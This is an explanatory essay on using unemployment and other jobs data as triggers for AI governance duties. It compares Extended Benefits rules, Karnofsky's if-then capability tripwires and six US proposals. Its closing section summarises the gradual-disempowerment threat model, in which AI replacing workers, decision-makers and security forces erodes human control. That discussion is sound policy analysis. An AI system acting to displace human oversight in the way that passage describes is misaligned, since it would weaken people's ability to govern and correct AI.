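# Labor market indicators as triggers for AI safety and governance commitments

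## What a trigger is and why jobs data might serve as one

A labor market trigger for artificial intelligence (AI) is a rule, set in advance, that creates a duty when a published measure of jobs or pay passes a stated level. The duty might fall on developers (companies that build AI models), deployers (companies that use the models in their own work), or a government. The duty might be a payment, a report, an added safeguard, or a slowdown in development. Most proposals for such rules, and most of the data they would use, are American.

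Labor market triggers combine two existing practices. Governments have long tied public spending to unemployment figures, so that help starts without a new vote. More recently, AI developers have promised to add safeguards once their models can do certain dangerous things. A labor market trigger uses the kind of data that unemployment insurance relies on, and more ambitious versions use that data to activate the kind of obligations found in AI safety policy.

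As of late 2026, American labor data showed little sign of mass displacement, in which AI does work that people once did. In *Number of people seeking unemployment aid ticks higher yet still low historically*, Rugaber (2026) reported for the Associated Press that weekly claims for unemployment benefits, a rough proxy for layoffs, had stayed below 220,000 all year. Economists watching for an effect of AI had seen no pickup in layoffs. Some companies may have been putting off hiring while they installed the technology, which would show up differently in the statistics than layoffs do.

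### The parts of a trigger

Extended Benefits, an American program created by a 1970 law, already uses jobs data as a trigger. States pay regular unemployment benefits for a limited number of weeks, and the program adds more weeks when unemployment in the state is high. The Department of Labor's *Federal-State Unemployment Compensation Program* (2016), a regulation on how to compute one of the program's triggers, gives enough detail to examine each part of that trigger.

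Its indicator, the quantity it tracks, is the state's seasonally adjusted unemployment rate, averaged over the latest three months. To meet its threshold, the level at which it fires, that average must be at least 6.5 percent and also at least 110 percent of the average for the same months in one or both of the two preceding years. The Department calls the comparison with earlier years the look-back, which is meant to limit the extra weeks to states where unemployment is both high and rising.

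A persistence rule requires the indicator to stay past the threshold for a set time before anything happens. Extended Benefits gets some of that effect from averaging, since one bad month makes up only a third of the figure. To prevent rapid switching, once the extra benefits turn on or off, they stay that way for at least 13 weeks, whatever the later numbers. The party bound is the state, which must pay up to 13 more weeks of benefits, or up to 20 if the average reaches 8 percent and also passes the look-back. Federal law gives the state a strong reason to comply, because employers there can claim a credit against federal unemployment tax only if state law provides for extended benefits.

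Each part has caused trouble at some point. The program's original indicator, a rate based on benefit claims, failed to trigger the extra weeks in many states during the recession of the early 1990s. In 1992, Congress gave states the option of using the broader unemployment rate. The look-back caused trouble too, because a state that stays at 9 percent for three years fails it, since its rate is no higher than before. In 2010, Congress temporarily let states compare against three prior years instead of two.

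Even the rounding method can determine whether a state gets extra weeks. Suppose a state averages 6.9 percent now and averaged 6.3 percent in the better of the two comparison years. The ratio is 1.095. Before April 2011, the Department dropped the extra digits and got 109 percent, which was too low to trigger the extra weeks. Since then it has rounded, so the same ratio becomes 110 percent and triggers them.

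The Department of Labor's *Trigger Notice No. 2020-41* (2020) shows how the program worked during the pandemic. In late October 2020, California's three-month average unemployment rate was 11.9 percent, about three times its level a year earlier, and 20 extra weeks of benefits were available. Alabama's average was 6.7 percent, more than double its level a year earlier, which also met both parts of the threshold. Yet Alabama's extra weeks had ended in September, evidently because the threshold applies only in states that have written the optional indicator into their own law, and Alabama had not done so.

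### If-then commitments

The closest parallel in AI policy is the if-then commitment, which Holden Karnofsky described in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. A developer promises to have safeguards Y in place for any model with dangerous capability X, and to delay deployment or further development until those safeguards are ready. Karnofsky calls capability X a tripwire.

In the primer's extended example, the tripwire is a model's ability to give a malicious person with no special expertise good enough advice to have a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. Karnofsky suggests that "substantial" might mean more than 10 percent. Once a model can do this, its developer may deploy it only in ways that would reliably stop even a determined user from getting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the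 numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it.

Developers and government institutes run capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, to find out whether it is near the tripwire. Ideally, testers would give novices the model and some laboratory equipment and see how far they got. Because that is slow, expensive and in this case dangerous, they mostly use easier substitutes, such as biology questions that a model would have to answer well before it could be much help.

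All five parts except persistence are recognizable here. An unemployment rate fluctuates from month to month, so it makes sense to wait for confirmation. But a model that can coach someone in building a weapon today will still be able to do so next month. Karnofsky recommends erring on the early side, with a buffer so that the duties begin when tests suggest the tripwire is close.

Much of the appeal of triggers is political. People who think a dangerous capability is imminent can sign the same commitment as people who think it will never arrive, because the doubters expect to have to do little beyond the testing. A jobs trigger allows a similar compromise between people who expect mass displacement and people who do not, provided the doubters trust that an ordinary recession won't set it off.

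Several developers had already published frontier safety frameworks, which are voluntary policies that link capability thresholds to safeguards. Karnofsky acknowledges that voluntary promises are unlikely to hold back companies racing for large markets, so regulation has to follow. He adds that early versions of these commitments may need an escape clause in case a less careful rival is about to build something more capable.

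Karnofsky also concedes that if-then commitments are better suited to dangers that someone can prevent than to risks that build up over many smaller incidents. For those risks, he thinks it may be better to notice what is going wrong and react. Job loss looks much more like an accumulation of small incidents than like a weapon attack. A labor market trigger partly combines the two approaches, because lawmakers wait for observed harm but decide beforehand how to respond.

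### The statistics

Most of the American figures come from two monthly surveys, and *The Employment Situation* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics' jobs report for October, defines the terms. One survey asks about 60,000 households what each person aged 16 or over did in a particular week. Anyone who did any paid work counts as employed. People count as unemployed if they had no work, were available for it, and had made some active effort to find it in the past four weeks, though those on temporary layoff who expect to be called back need not have searched. The labor force is the employed plus the unemployed. Everyone else is outside it, including people who would like a job but have not looked recently.

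The headline unemployment rate, or U-3, is the percentage of the labor force that is unemployed. In October 2026, 7.068 million people were unemployed in a labor force of 170.683 million, a rate of 4.1 percent.

U-4 is a little wider. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Table A-15. Alternative measures of labor underutilization* defines it as adding discouraged workers to both the top and the bottom of the fraction. These are people who want a job, are available, and looked in the past year, but have stopped because they believe there is no work for them. There were 448,000 of them in October, so U-4 is about 4.4 percent.

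The labor force participation rate is the percentage of civilians aged 16 and over, excluding people in institutions, who are in the labor force. It was 61.9 percent. It falls when people retire, return to study or give up looking for work, and the rate alone does not distinguish between these causes.

Payroll employment comes from the other survey, which covers about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. It counts jobs, so a person with two jobs is counted twice. It leaves out farm workers, private household workers and most of the self-employed, so it would not show a freelance translator losing every client to an AI system.

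Hires and openings come from a separate government survey, the Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey. Hires are the people employers add to their payrolls during a month, and openings are the positions they are trying to fill at the end of it. Labor's share of national income is the portion that goes to workers as pay and benefits rather than to profits, rent, interest and the like. It can fall even while everyone keeps a job, if output grows faster than pay.

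### How a hiring freeze can leave unemployment unchanged

Suppose a town has 10,000 adults, of whom 6,000 have jobs and 250 are looking for one. In a normal year, 60 workers retire and 60 young people take their places. One year, employers find that AI can do the retirees' work. They fire nobody but leave the 60 jobs unfilled, so employment falls by 1 percent. Assuming the town had no discouraged workers to begin with, the unemployment rate then depends on what the 60 young people do.

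| | Employed | Unemployed | Labor force | U-3 | U-4 | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | 6,000 | 250 | 6,250 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 62.5% |
| Freeze; the 60 keep looking | 5,940 | 310 | 6,250 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 62.5% |
| Freeze; the 60 look, then give up | 5,940 | 250 | 6,190 | 4.0% | 5.0% | 61.9% |
| Freeze; the 60 never look | 5,940 | 250 | 6,190 | 4.0% | 4.0% | 61.9% |

The town loses the same 60 jobs in every version of the freeze. If the young people search for work, the headline unemployment rate (U-3) rises by one percentage point. If they search and then give up because they think there are no jobs, U-3 returns to 4.0 percent and only U-4 and participation have changed. If they hear that nobody is hiring and stay in school or at home without ever applying, U-4 doesn't count them either, because it includes discouraged workers only if they looked for work in the past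 year. The loss still shows up in participation, employment and hires.

The same arithmetic applied in November 2026. Rainey (2026), in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*, reported that payrolls shrank by 6,000 when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet unemployment fell from 4.1 to 4.0 percent because the labor force shrank by about 178,000. These figures are not evidence about AI, and they are weak evidence even of job loss, because the Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the margin of error on a monthly payroll change at about 122,000 either way. Economists disagreed about what the report meant. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics saw a country so near full employment that few people were left to hire, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called the report "shockingly weak."

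There is better evidence that the mechanism operates among young workers. In *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, Atkinson and Yamco of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas used the household survey to follow people in and out of jobs. They sorted occupations by exposure, an estimate of how much of the work AI could do. Among workers aged 20 to 24, the most exposed third of occupations fell from 16.4 percent of employment in November 2022 to 15.5 percent in September 2025. The main cause was that fewer young people were moving straight from outside the labor force into these jobs. Layoffs did not explain the drop, and unemployed people in this group had no more trouble finding work than other unemployed people.

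Unemployment rates by occupation might not reveal this either, because the survey records an unemployed person's last job. A computer science graduate who never gets hired as a programmer does not count as an unemployed programmer. Atkinson and Yamco stress that the effect is small, adding at most 0.1 percentage points to the national unemployment rate, and that something other than AI may be causing it.

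This pattern is far from universal. The St. Louis Fed's *How Shifts in Labor Supply and Demand Shape Outcomes for Young Workers* (2026) covered people aged 18 to 24 in all occupations between April 2023 and December 2025. Their unemployment rate rose by 3.51 percentage points, while their participation rate fell by only 0.35 points. So most of those who missed out on work kept looking for it, as in the second row of the table. A trigger based on youth unemployment would have registered the change, but one based on the national rate would have registered much less. Workers aged 20 to 24 make up about 9 percent of the labor force, so a rise of 3.5 points among them adds only about 0.3 points to the national rate.

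### Two reasons for watching jobs data

People who want a jobs trigger tend to have one of two reasons. The first is that lost work is a harm in itself, because people who lose a job, or never get a first one, go without income and the experience that would have led to the next job. On this view, jobs figures measure the harm that the rule is meant to limit or repair, much as the unemployment rate does for Extended Benefits. The natural obligations are then payments, retraining and perhaps limits on how fast employers replace people.

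The other reason is that lost work is evidence of what AI can do outside a test. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, acknowledges that a gap remains between a model that passes tests in a controlled environment and one that materially raises risks in the world. He proposes to narrow it with "limit evals," the hardest tests anyone could practically run, but notes that a model might pass even those and still lack the dangerous capability. An employer that leaves a post empty because AI now does the work has tried AI with real customers and deadlines, and with its own money at stake. If thousands of employers do the same, the employment figures reflect their combined judgments. The obligations that fit this reason are those in if-then commitments: stronger safeguards, tighter security, and, in the extreme case, a pause.

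## Reading the proposals made so far: what is measured, at what level, and who is bound

By late 2026, American politicians and AI companies had proposed at least six labor market triggers. Most treat lost work as a harm and respond with payments, retraining or public jobs. Of the six, only Anthropic's would also limit how fast companies replace people when unemployment is high. None would pause AI development, require developers to be licensed, or tighten a model's safeguards because a jobs figure had passed some level.

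Other bills on AI and jobs have no trigger and would apply regardless of the unemployment rate. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) lists several, including a bipartisan bill to improve federal tracking of layoffs in which AI is a substantial factor, and Senator Bernie Sanders's bill for a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI.

### Longer unemployment benefits

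Senator Ron Wyden of Oregon, the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, proposed building on the existing unemployment benefits system. His Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, released on October 23, 2026, would lengthen benefits during downturns. Benefits could last 52 weeks once the unemployment rate reached 8.5 percent, compared with the current standard of up to 26 weeks, according to *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026).

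The change is smaller for some states than that comparison suggests. A state that pays 26 regular weeks and has adopted the optional indicator for Extended Benefits can already add 20 weeks, for a total of 46, when its average unemployment rate passes 8 percent. States that pay fewer regular weeks would gain more, because the bill also requires at least 26 regular weeks.

Wyden's bill builds on an earlier one, and Senator Bennet's office (2025) summarized the triggers in that version. A state would get 13 extra weeks if it met any one of these conditions:

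- State or national unemployment averages at least 5.5 percent over three months.
- The national three-month average is at least 0.5 percentage points above its lowest level in the preceding 12 months.
- The insured unemployment rate, which counts people claiming benefits as a share of workers covered by the system, reaches 5 percent.

The middle condition is much more sensitive than anything in the current program. If the year's lowest average had been 4.1 percent, a rise to 4.6 percent would make the extra weeks available in every state. Today a state using the optional indicator must reach 6.5 percent and also pass the look-back. These are the 2025 levels, and the 2026 bill revises the triggers in a separate section.

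The duties fall on governments. Under the U.S. Congress' *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), the federal government would fund all of extended benefits, up from the current half. States would also have to meet new minimum standards regardless of economic conditions, and would have until January 2028 to meet the 26-week floor.

The Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security, Fair Contributions* (2026) addresses AI most directly through "Transition Wages," which would support workers displaced by AI who want to retrain. Somebody would have to decide whether AI caused each worker's job loss. The longer benefits require no such decision, so a laid-off carpenter and a laid-off copywriter would both get them.

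The committee's own release calls Wyden's bill draft legislation, and the text it published has blanks for the bill number and receiving committee. Blake and *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (CBS News, 2026) both reported that Wyden had introduced the bill.

### A duty on federal agencies

According to Axios' *Schatz plots AI jobs bills*, Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned a trigger that would start "an automatic, whole of government response" if unemployment exceeded 5.5 percent for two quarters. Grant and loan programs, regulators and policymakers would then have to prioritize effects on employment.

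The two-quarter requirement is a persistence rule, which is rare among these proposals, but it would have to be defined more precisely before anyone could apply it. Suppose unemployment is 5.6, 5.4 and 5.7 percent in the three months of one quarter, and 5.6 percent in every month of the next. Both quarterly averages are above 5.5 percent, so a rule based on averages would be triggered, but a rule that requires every month to exceed 5.5 percent would not.

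The obligation to give priority to employment is also vague. A grant program for roads can favor projects that hire more people. It is less clear what a medical regulator should do with an AI product that is safe and accurate but would replace technicians. Schatz's trigger restrains AI if the obligation lets the regulator delay the product, but mainly adds paperwork if it only requires a few paragraphs about jobs in each decision.

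In February 2026, Schatz's office described the plan as one of two bills to come within months. The other would place a progressive excise tax on AI companies' revenue to fund retraining, with a living stipend and health benefits for participants.

### A tax rate that follows unemployment

The AI Tax and Work Protection Act, H.R. 10044, proposed by Representative Greg Casar of Texas and two other House Democrats, would instead require AI companies to pay a tax. The rate would be low from the start and climb as unemployment rose. The money would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor, which would award grants to create jobs in fields such as child care, housing and infrastructure.

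The indicator is U-4, the rate that adds discouraged workers to the unemployed. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from a service that tracks legislation, sets out the calculation. Each year a company would work out two amounts and pay the larger:

- Token amount = token rate × market value of the tokens its models process. Tokens are the small units of text in which companies measure AI use.
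- Transaction amount = transaction rate × payments for its AI services, plus certain dealings with related companies.

When U-4 is 5 percent or lower, the token rate is 2 percent and the transaction rate is 3 percent. When U-4 exceeds 5 percent, formulas in the bill raise both rates.

Suppose a company sells $10 billion of AI services a year and processes tokens worth $12 billion, because it gives some use away. Its token amount is $240 million and its transaction amount is $300 million, so it owes the larger amount, $300 million. It would owe the token amount only if its tokens were worth more than $15 billion, one and a half times its sales. Once U-4 passed 5 percent, each percentage point the formulas added to the transaction rate would cost the company another $100 million.

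U-4 was about 4.4 percent in October, so the starting rates would have applied. Roughly one million more people would have had to move from work to unemployment to bring U-4 to 5 percent. The headline rate would then have been only about 4.75 percent, so anyone watching it instead of U-4 would have expected the tax to start rising later than it would.

Developers would pay most of the tax. Open-weight models are an exception, because anyone can download and run them without buying access from the developer. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, explains that the company deploying such a model would pay if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. A tax authority would then need to establish what the model was for, which could be hard. For example, a hospital might adopt one to answer patients' questions at night and find a year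 later that it needs fewer receptionists.

In the same release, Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University, argues that the tax suits both people who expect AI to replace millions of jobs and people who don't. If Silicon Valley's forecast is wrong, she says, the tax will raise little revenue. That is only partly true, because the starting rates apply to sales, not lost jobs. If AI companies had taxable sales of $500 billion and displaced nobody, a 3 percent tax would still raise $15 billion a year. Only the increase above 5 percent works as a trigger.

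That distinction also matters for an objection from the Tax Foundation, a think tank that opposes an AI excise tax. It argues that there is no evidence yet of massive disruption, and that it would be a mistake to design policy on the assumption that such disruption is imminent. This is a good objection to the starting rates. It is weaker against the increases, which take effect only if unemployment rises, although an ordinary recession would trigger them too.

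#### Whether the tax would slow anything down

Casar wrote in The American Prospect that the tax should "slow down job loss" as well as pay for public employment. The Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* argues that these aims conflict. A tax high enough to cut AI use sharply leaves less to tax, while one that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down.

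At its starting rates, H.R. 10044 looks more likely to raise money than to stop employers from replacing workers. Suppose an employer can replace a $60,000 job with $10,000 of AI services a year. If the seller passes on the whole 3 percent tax, the employer pays $300 more, which would hardly change the decision. The tax might change it where the worker and the software cost almost the same. The rates would have to rise a lot for the tax to do much more.

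In Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, Brookings Institution economists Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon doubt that a tax specifically on AI would achieve much. They warn that it would slow adoption without necessarily raising enough to deal with the national debt. They would rather change how capital is taxed in general, because capital income is already taxed more lightly than wages and most of AI's gains are likely to go to capital.

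Many economists would prefer a higher corporate tax, which lets companies make the most of AI before the government takes a share. Casar answered this objection, which is similar to the previous one, in a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*. A tax on AI itself "would grow as unemployment grows," he said, whereas corporate profits may have nothing to do with AI. This is a reasonable answer if AI caused the unemployment. In an ordinary recession, though, the tax rate would rise because of job losses the AI companies had not caused, and their sales might be falling at the same time.

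The bill has not moved far. Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) on August 6, and it was referred to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. Any bill that Congress has not passed by the end of its current term in early January 2027 will lapse, so Casar and Wyden would have to reintroduce their bills. Osmonbekov asked OpenAI and Anthropic whether they supported the AI taxes then before Congress, and neither responded.

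### Conditions without a number

Alex Bores, who co-wrote New York's law on frontier AI safety, proposed an "AI Dividend" while running for the US House as a Democrat. Axios's *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth* quotes a campaign memo that describes direct payments to Americans "if and when AI meaningfully displaces American workers." The money would come from a modest tax on AI use, public shareholdings in frontier AI companies, and changes to tax rules that reward AI investment when it leads to less work.

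Bores compares the plan to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting a fire. An insurer and a homeowner can usually agree on whether a house has burned down, but "meaningfully displaces" is harder to establish. Before starting a payment, officials would need an indicator, a level that triggers the payment, and a way to separate AI's effect from other causes.

The dividend would also pay for training and, unusually, for the government's capacity to "govern AI safely and fund independent oversight." Job losses would therefore help fund oversight of AI developers, but would not change what those developers had to do.

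In April 2026, OpenAI published a set of policy ideas that included "adaptive safety nets." As summarized in OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, governments would first make sure that existing programs, such as unemployment insurance and food assistance, could handle a surge in demand. They would then define automatic support (cash, training and wage insurance) that would expand "when AI-driven disruption exceeds defined thresholds." The summary also doesn't specify which indicator to use or what level would trigger the support.

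The same list includes stronger safety measures, but OpenAI ties them to what a model can do. For example, it suggests preparing for a time when a few highly capable models need audits before and after release because they threaten national security. The list does not connect these measures to job losses, which lead to benefits instead.

Some critics think the gaps in OpenAI's plan are its main problem. On a personal website, YLH asks who would define the metrics, set the thresholds and control the data, and warns that whoever does so could keep the safety net from ever starting. The source is weak, but the point is sound, because a benefit that starts automatically at 25 percent unemployment would pay nothing in almost any year.

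The Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* is more favorable to adaptive safety nets, but it objects to the eligibility rule in OpenAI's proposal, which suggests temporary help for workers hit by "industry-specific displacement." The institute compares this with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a defunct program for workers who lost jobs to foreign trade. That program's restrictive rules kept many people out. A bookkeeper whose hospital replaces the accounts department with AI could easily miss out under such a rule, since hospitals may still be hiring. The institute also wants AI companies to pay into the system.

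Fortune (2026) reported a harsher view, that OpenAI's ideas were a cover for "regulatory nihilism." The suspicion is understandable, because the safety net would cost OpenAI nothing directly and would not restrict its products. But OpenAI also proposed shifting taxes toward capital and AI-driven gains, which would be odd if its whole purpose were to avoid paying.

OpenAI called the ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" and asked others to improve them. By June 9, it had received more than 400 responses and was reviewing applicants for research grants, according to its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026).

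Bores and OpenAI both name AI as the cause of the harm, but neither gives a figure for its trigger. Wyden, Schatz and Casar give figures, but their triggers respond to unemployment from any cause. Setting a figure for overall unemployment is much easier than setting one for unemployment caused by AI.

### Anthropic's tiers and the pace of displacement

Anthropic (2026) published an Economic Policy Framework in June. The company wants responses to match the severity of the disruption AI causes, and it uses the ordinary unemployment rate as the "primary trigger." The framework describes three tiers.

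| Tier | Unemployment rate | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 5% | Investment accounts for every American, wage insurance, training grants, tax credits for companies that keep and retrain workers |
| 2 | About 10% | Longer unemployment benefits, help for workers in hard-hit industries, monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out |
| 3 | Above historical peaks | Long-term income support, new taxes, possibly a basic income or a national fund that owns shares in AI companies |

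The first tier is barely a trigger, because Anthropic recommends starting those measures now. The investment accounts, for example, need years to grow before anyone has to draw on them. The first unemployment rate that would trigger something new is therefore 10 percent. With October's labor force, 10 million more people would have to be unemployed to reach that rate, compared with about 2.3 million more for Schatz's 5.5 percent.

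The top tier needs a definition of the historical peak, which could be the monthly unemployment rate of nearly 15 percent in April 2020 or the roughly 25 percent that economists estimate for 1933. The difference is about 17 million people in today's labor force. The framework also has no averaging period or persistence rule for any tier, and 7.5 percent falls halfway between the first two tiers. Anthropic offers the framework as a guide to severity, which is reasonable for a policy paper, but it is too imprecise to copy into a statute.

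Anthropic chose the unemployment rate because people understand it, the government measures it regularly, and it directly captures the health of the labor market. The last reason is questionable, because a hiring freeze can leave the rate unchanged, and Anthropic itself opens with evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. Anthropic also wants governments to watch participation, underemployment, wages and labor's share of national income, but it gives no levels for them.

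#### Rules on the pace of displacement

The most restrictive idea in the six proposals takes up only a few sentences. If disruption exceeds what the economy can absorb, at the levels in Tier 2, Anthropic would support regulations and incentives "that manage the pace of displacement." These would apply to individual companies, and they would have to bind all of them at once, because a company that slowed down alone would lose business to its rivals. Karnofsky addressed the same concern by suggesting an escape clause instead.

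The framework does not specify which companies "everyone" includes. A limit on the pace of displacement would most naturally bind deployers, since they are the ones replacing workers. But in the same passage Anthropic says that policymakers should consider the pace of AI "rollout," and a rule on rollout could apply to developers. For example, a government could require employers to give a year's notice before replacing a department, or it could tell developers to hold back a product. Only the second would directly affect Anthropic's releases, though the first would also reduce its sales.

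The Tier 2 measures that Anthropic describes in detail all support workers. Anthropic cites economic research in favor of steering the rollout of a disruptive technology, but does not say what a rule should limit, by how much, or for how long.

A skeptic could say that this arrangement suits an AI company very well. Anthropic would be free of any such limit until unemployment had more than doubled, and even then it would be promising only to support a law that somebody else had to pass. The framework binds nobody, including Anthropic. But it does call for reporting requirements on AI companies before any threshold is reached, and Anthropic says it is willing to pay its fair share of taxes. Osmonbekov reported that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested a 3 percent tax on revenue from the use of AI models, while acknowledging that the tax was against his own economic interest. The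 starting transaction rate in H.R. 10044 is also 3 percent.

Anthropic says it will revise its proposals as evidence accumulates. It based them on AI that existed in June 2026 or would arrive within about a year, so a law drafted from them in 2027 would already rest on old assumptions.

### Who would have to act

Five of the six proposals would move public money when the trigger fires, or more of it in Casar's case. The sixth, Schatz's, would redirect existing programs. Only Anthropic's calls for direct limits on displacement. Casar's tax would add a weak restraint through prices, and Schatz's trigger might restrain AI if regulators read it broadly. The table sorts the proposals by who would have to act, with Anthropic's in two rows because it would bind both governments and companies.

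| Who is bound | Proposal | When it fires | Moves public money? | Restrains AI? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal government and states | Wyden's benefits bill | 8.5% unemployment for 52 weeks of benefits | Yes | No | Draft text released October 2026 |
| Federal agencies | Schatz's jobs bill | Unemployment above 5.5% for two quarters | Redirects existing programs | Possibly, through regulators | Planned as of February 2026 |
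| Government | Bores's AI Dividend | AI "meaningfully displaces" workers | Yes | Slightly, through tax rules | Campaign proposal |
| Government | OpenAI's adaptive safety nets | AI-driven disruption passes "defined thresholds" | Yes | No | Discussion paper, April 2026 |
| Government | Anthropic's income support | About 10% unemployment, then above historical peaks | Yes | No | Company policy paper, June 2026 |
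| Developers, and some deployers of open-weight models | Casar's H.R. 10044 | Rates rise when U-4 passes 5% | Yes | Slightly, through prices | In House committees since August 2026 |
| Companies, with developers or deployers not specified | Anthropic's rules on the pace of displacement | About 10% unemployment | No | Yes | Company policy paper, June 2026 |

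## Deciding what the trigger is for

Most proposals from politicians and AI companies would soften the effects of lost work but do little to prevent it. A more ambitious trigger could aim to limit displacement itself, keep people from losing influence as employers and governments stop needing their work, or detect AI models that have become dangerous.

These purposes sometimes conflict, and they call for different indicators and obligations. For example, taxing AI companies to pay displaced workers makes displacement easier to bear, but it could leave people dependent on a government that no longer needs them.

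### Limiting displacement

The argument for slowing or redirecting AI, rather than paying the people it displaces, depends on how hard it is to pay them. *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2021) models an economy in which a planner chooses the technology. A planner who can move money freely between people should choose the technology that produces the most and share the proceeds, because slowing automation would leave less to share.

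If a planner cannot redistribute income, people live on what their labor or capital earns. Those earnings depend on the technology, so it can be worth giving up some output to raise wages. Korinek and Stiglitz place most real governments between this case and that of a planner who can redistribute freely. They think a country might struggle to sustain the large transfers it would need if AI displaced much of the workforce. They also point out that jobs give people identity, pride and meaning as well as income.

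One version of the model reduces automation to a single number, A, the fraction of tasks that machines do. With K units of capital and L units of labor:

Output = (K/A)^A × (L/(1 − A))^(1 − A)

Owners of capital receive a fraction A of the output, and workers receive the rest. Suppose the economy has as much capital as labor and can produce at most $100 billion. It reaches that maximum when machines do half the tasks, which is also the share companies would choose if left alone.

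| Tasks automated | Output | Workers receive | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $100.0 billion | $50.0 billion | $50.0 billion |
| 40% | $98.0 billion | $58.8 billion | $39.2 billion |
| 30% | $92.1 billion | $64.5 billion | $27.6 billion |

Holding automation at 40 percent costs $2 billion of output and gives workers $8.8 billion more. Lowering it to 30 percent costs another $5.9 billion and gives workers only $5.7 billion more.

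Slowing adoption lowers output in the model, which is the obvious objection to it. A government that could redistribute freely would do better to leave automation at 50 percent and transfer $8.8 billion from owners to workers. Workers would have the same income as under the 40 percent limit, and owners would have $2 billion more. So the limit makes sense only if the transfer isn't going to happen. The model also leaves out growth, so it does not count the output that a slowdown would forgo in later years.

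However, some automation does not raise output. Korinek and Stiglitz find that when workers have bargaining power, companies choose technology that makes them easier to replace, even if it is less efficient. Limiting that kind of automation could both protect workers and raise output.

Steering is also different from slowing everything down. A navigation system lets someone who doesn't know a city work there as a driver, while a self-driving car replaces the driver. A rule that delayed all AI products equally would hold back both. Korinek and Stiglitz would rather tax or subsidize particular kinds of innovation according to whom they help. They also suggest lowering taxes on labor, which currently encourage companies to replace workers.

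Officials would have to predict which products help workers, which is difficult because even tools that make workers more productive can reduce their pay. Ride-hailing platforms, for example, let drivers spend less time looking for passengers, but the supply of rides seems to have outgrown demand and lowered drivers' earnings.

The current version of *Steering Technological Progress* (Korinek and Stiglitz, 2026) adds two relevant results. First, steering is worth more where safety nets work badly, so the same unemployment rate could justify stronger limits in a state with meager benefits than in one with generous benefits. Second, as technology makes labor less valuable, the benefits of steering rise at first but decline beyond a critical point, after which the best policy shifts toward redistribution. A limit on displacement therefore needs a rule for ending it as well as one for starting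 it. Otherwise, the law could go on protecting jobs that produce very little when it would be better to pay people directly.

Anthropic cites this paper to support managing the pace of displacement and reaches a similar conclusion about when to stop. Anthropic distinguishes a temporary shock, after which the labor market recovers, from a lasting fall in demand for human work. Some measures that help in a temporary shock could do harm in a lasting decline because they tie income more closely to employment, so Anthropic expects to phase them out if disruption deepens.

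Jobs data suit this purpose well but are less useful for choosing between limits and transfers. A 10 percent unemployment rate looks the same in the first year of a shock whether the shock is temporary or permanent.

### Keeping people's influence

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could permanently lose control of their societies without any AI system seizing power. Businesses and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy. They also do so because they need people's work, and AI could remove that need.

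The process starts in the economy. American workers have received around 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of that output. If AI does most of the work, less money goes to workers, and businesses have less reason to make what workers want. A company that keeps people in charge of its decisions may lose to a rival that lets faster AI systems decide.

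Governments would also no longer need their citizens to be educated and productive if they were funded by taxes on AI companies instead of income taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries funded by oil revenue, whose rulers can be less attentive to the public. States also rely on soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. If AI takes over their work, a government could ignore protests that it would once have had to answer.

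These changes reinforce each other, because companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying and shaping public opinion, which makes further replacement easier.

The usual remedy for job loss, taxing AI companies and sending everyone a check, could make this worse. People would keep their incomes, but the government would gain economic leverage over them and lose a reason to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, since people must then rely on the state to keep acting in their interest. A basic income could therefore replace lost wages and still be a poor response to people's loss of influence.

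#### Would labor's share of income show it?

If the trigger is meant to detect people losing control of the economy, labor's share of income is a better indicator than unemployment. Suppose an economy produces $100 billion and pays workers $60 billion. AI then doubles output to $200 billion, total pay rises to $80 billion, and nobody loses a job. The average worker earns a third more, but labor's share has fallen from 60 to 40 percent. Kulveit and colleagues warn that people could grow richer in this way while controlling less of the economy.

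Wages alone could be misleading. In the paper's simplified simulation, wages rise as AI takes over more tasks, then collapse before AI has taken over all of them. A trigger based on falling wages would not be met during the years of rising wages, when people might still have the influence to change course.

But labor's share measures income, and workers can lose influence while their income stays the same. A bank might keep all its loan officers on full pay while they approve whatever an AI system recommends. Labor's share can also fall while workers keep some of the income and perhaps some influence. If they own shares in AI companies through their pension funds, some of their lost wages come back to them as profits, perhaps with a vote at shareholder meetings.

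Kulveit and colleagues therefore want other measures alongside labor's share, including AI's share of national output, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI systems, and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. They also suggest tracking how complex legislation becomes and how far governments rely on AI in lawmaking and security. Statistical agencies could not publish most of these figures yet, because someone would first have to define what counts as a decision made by AI.

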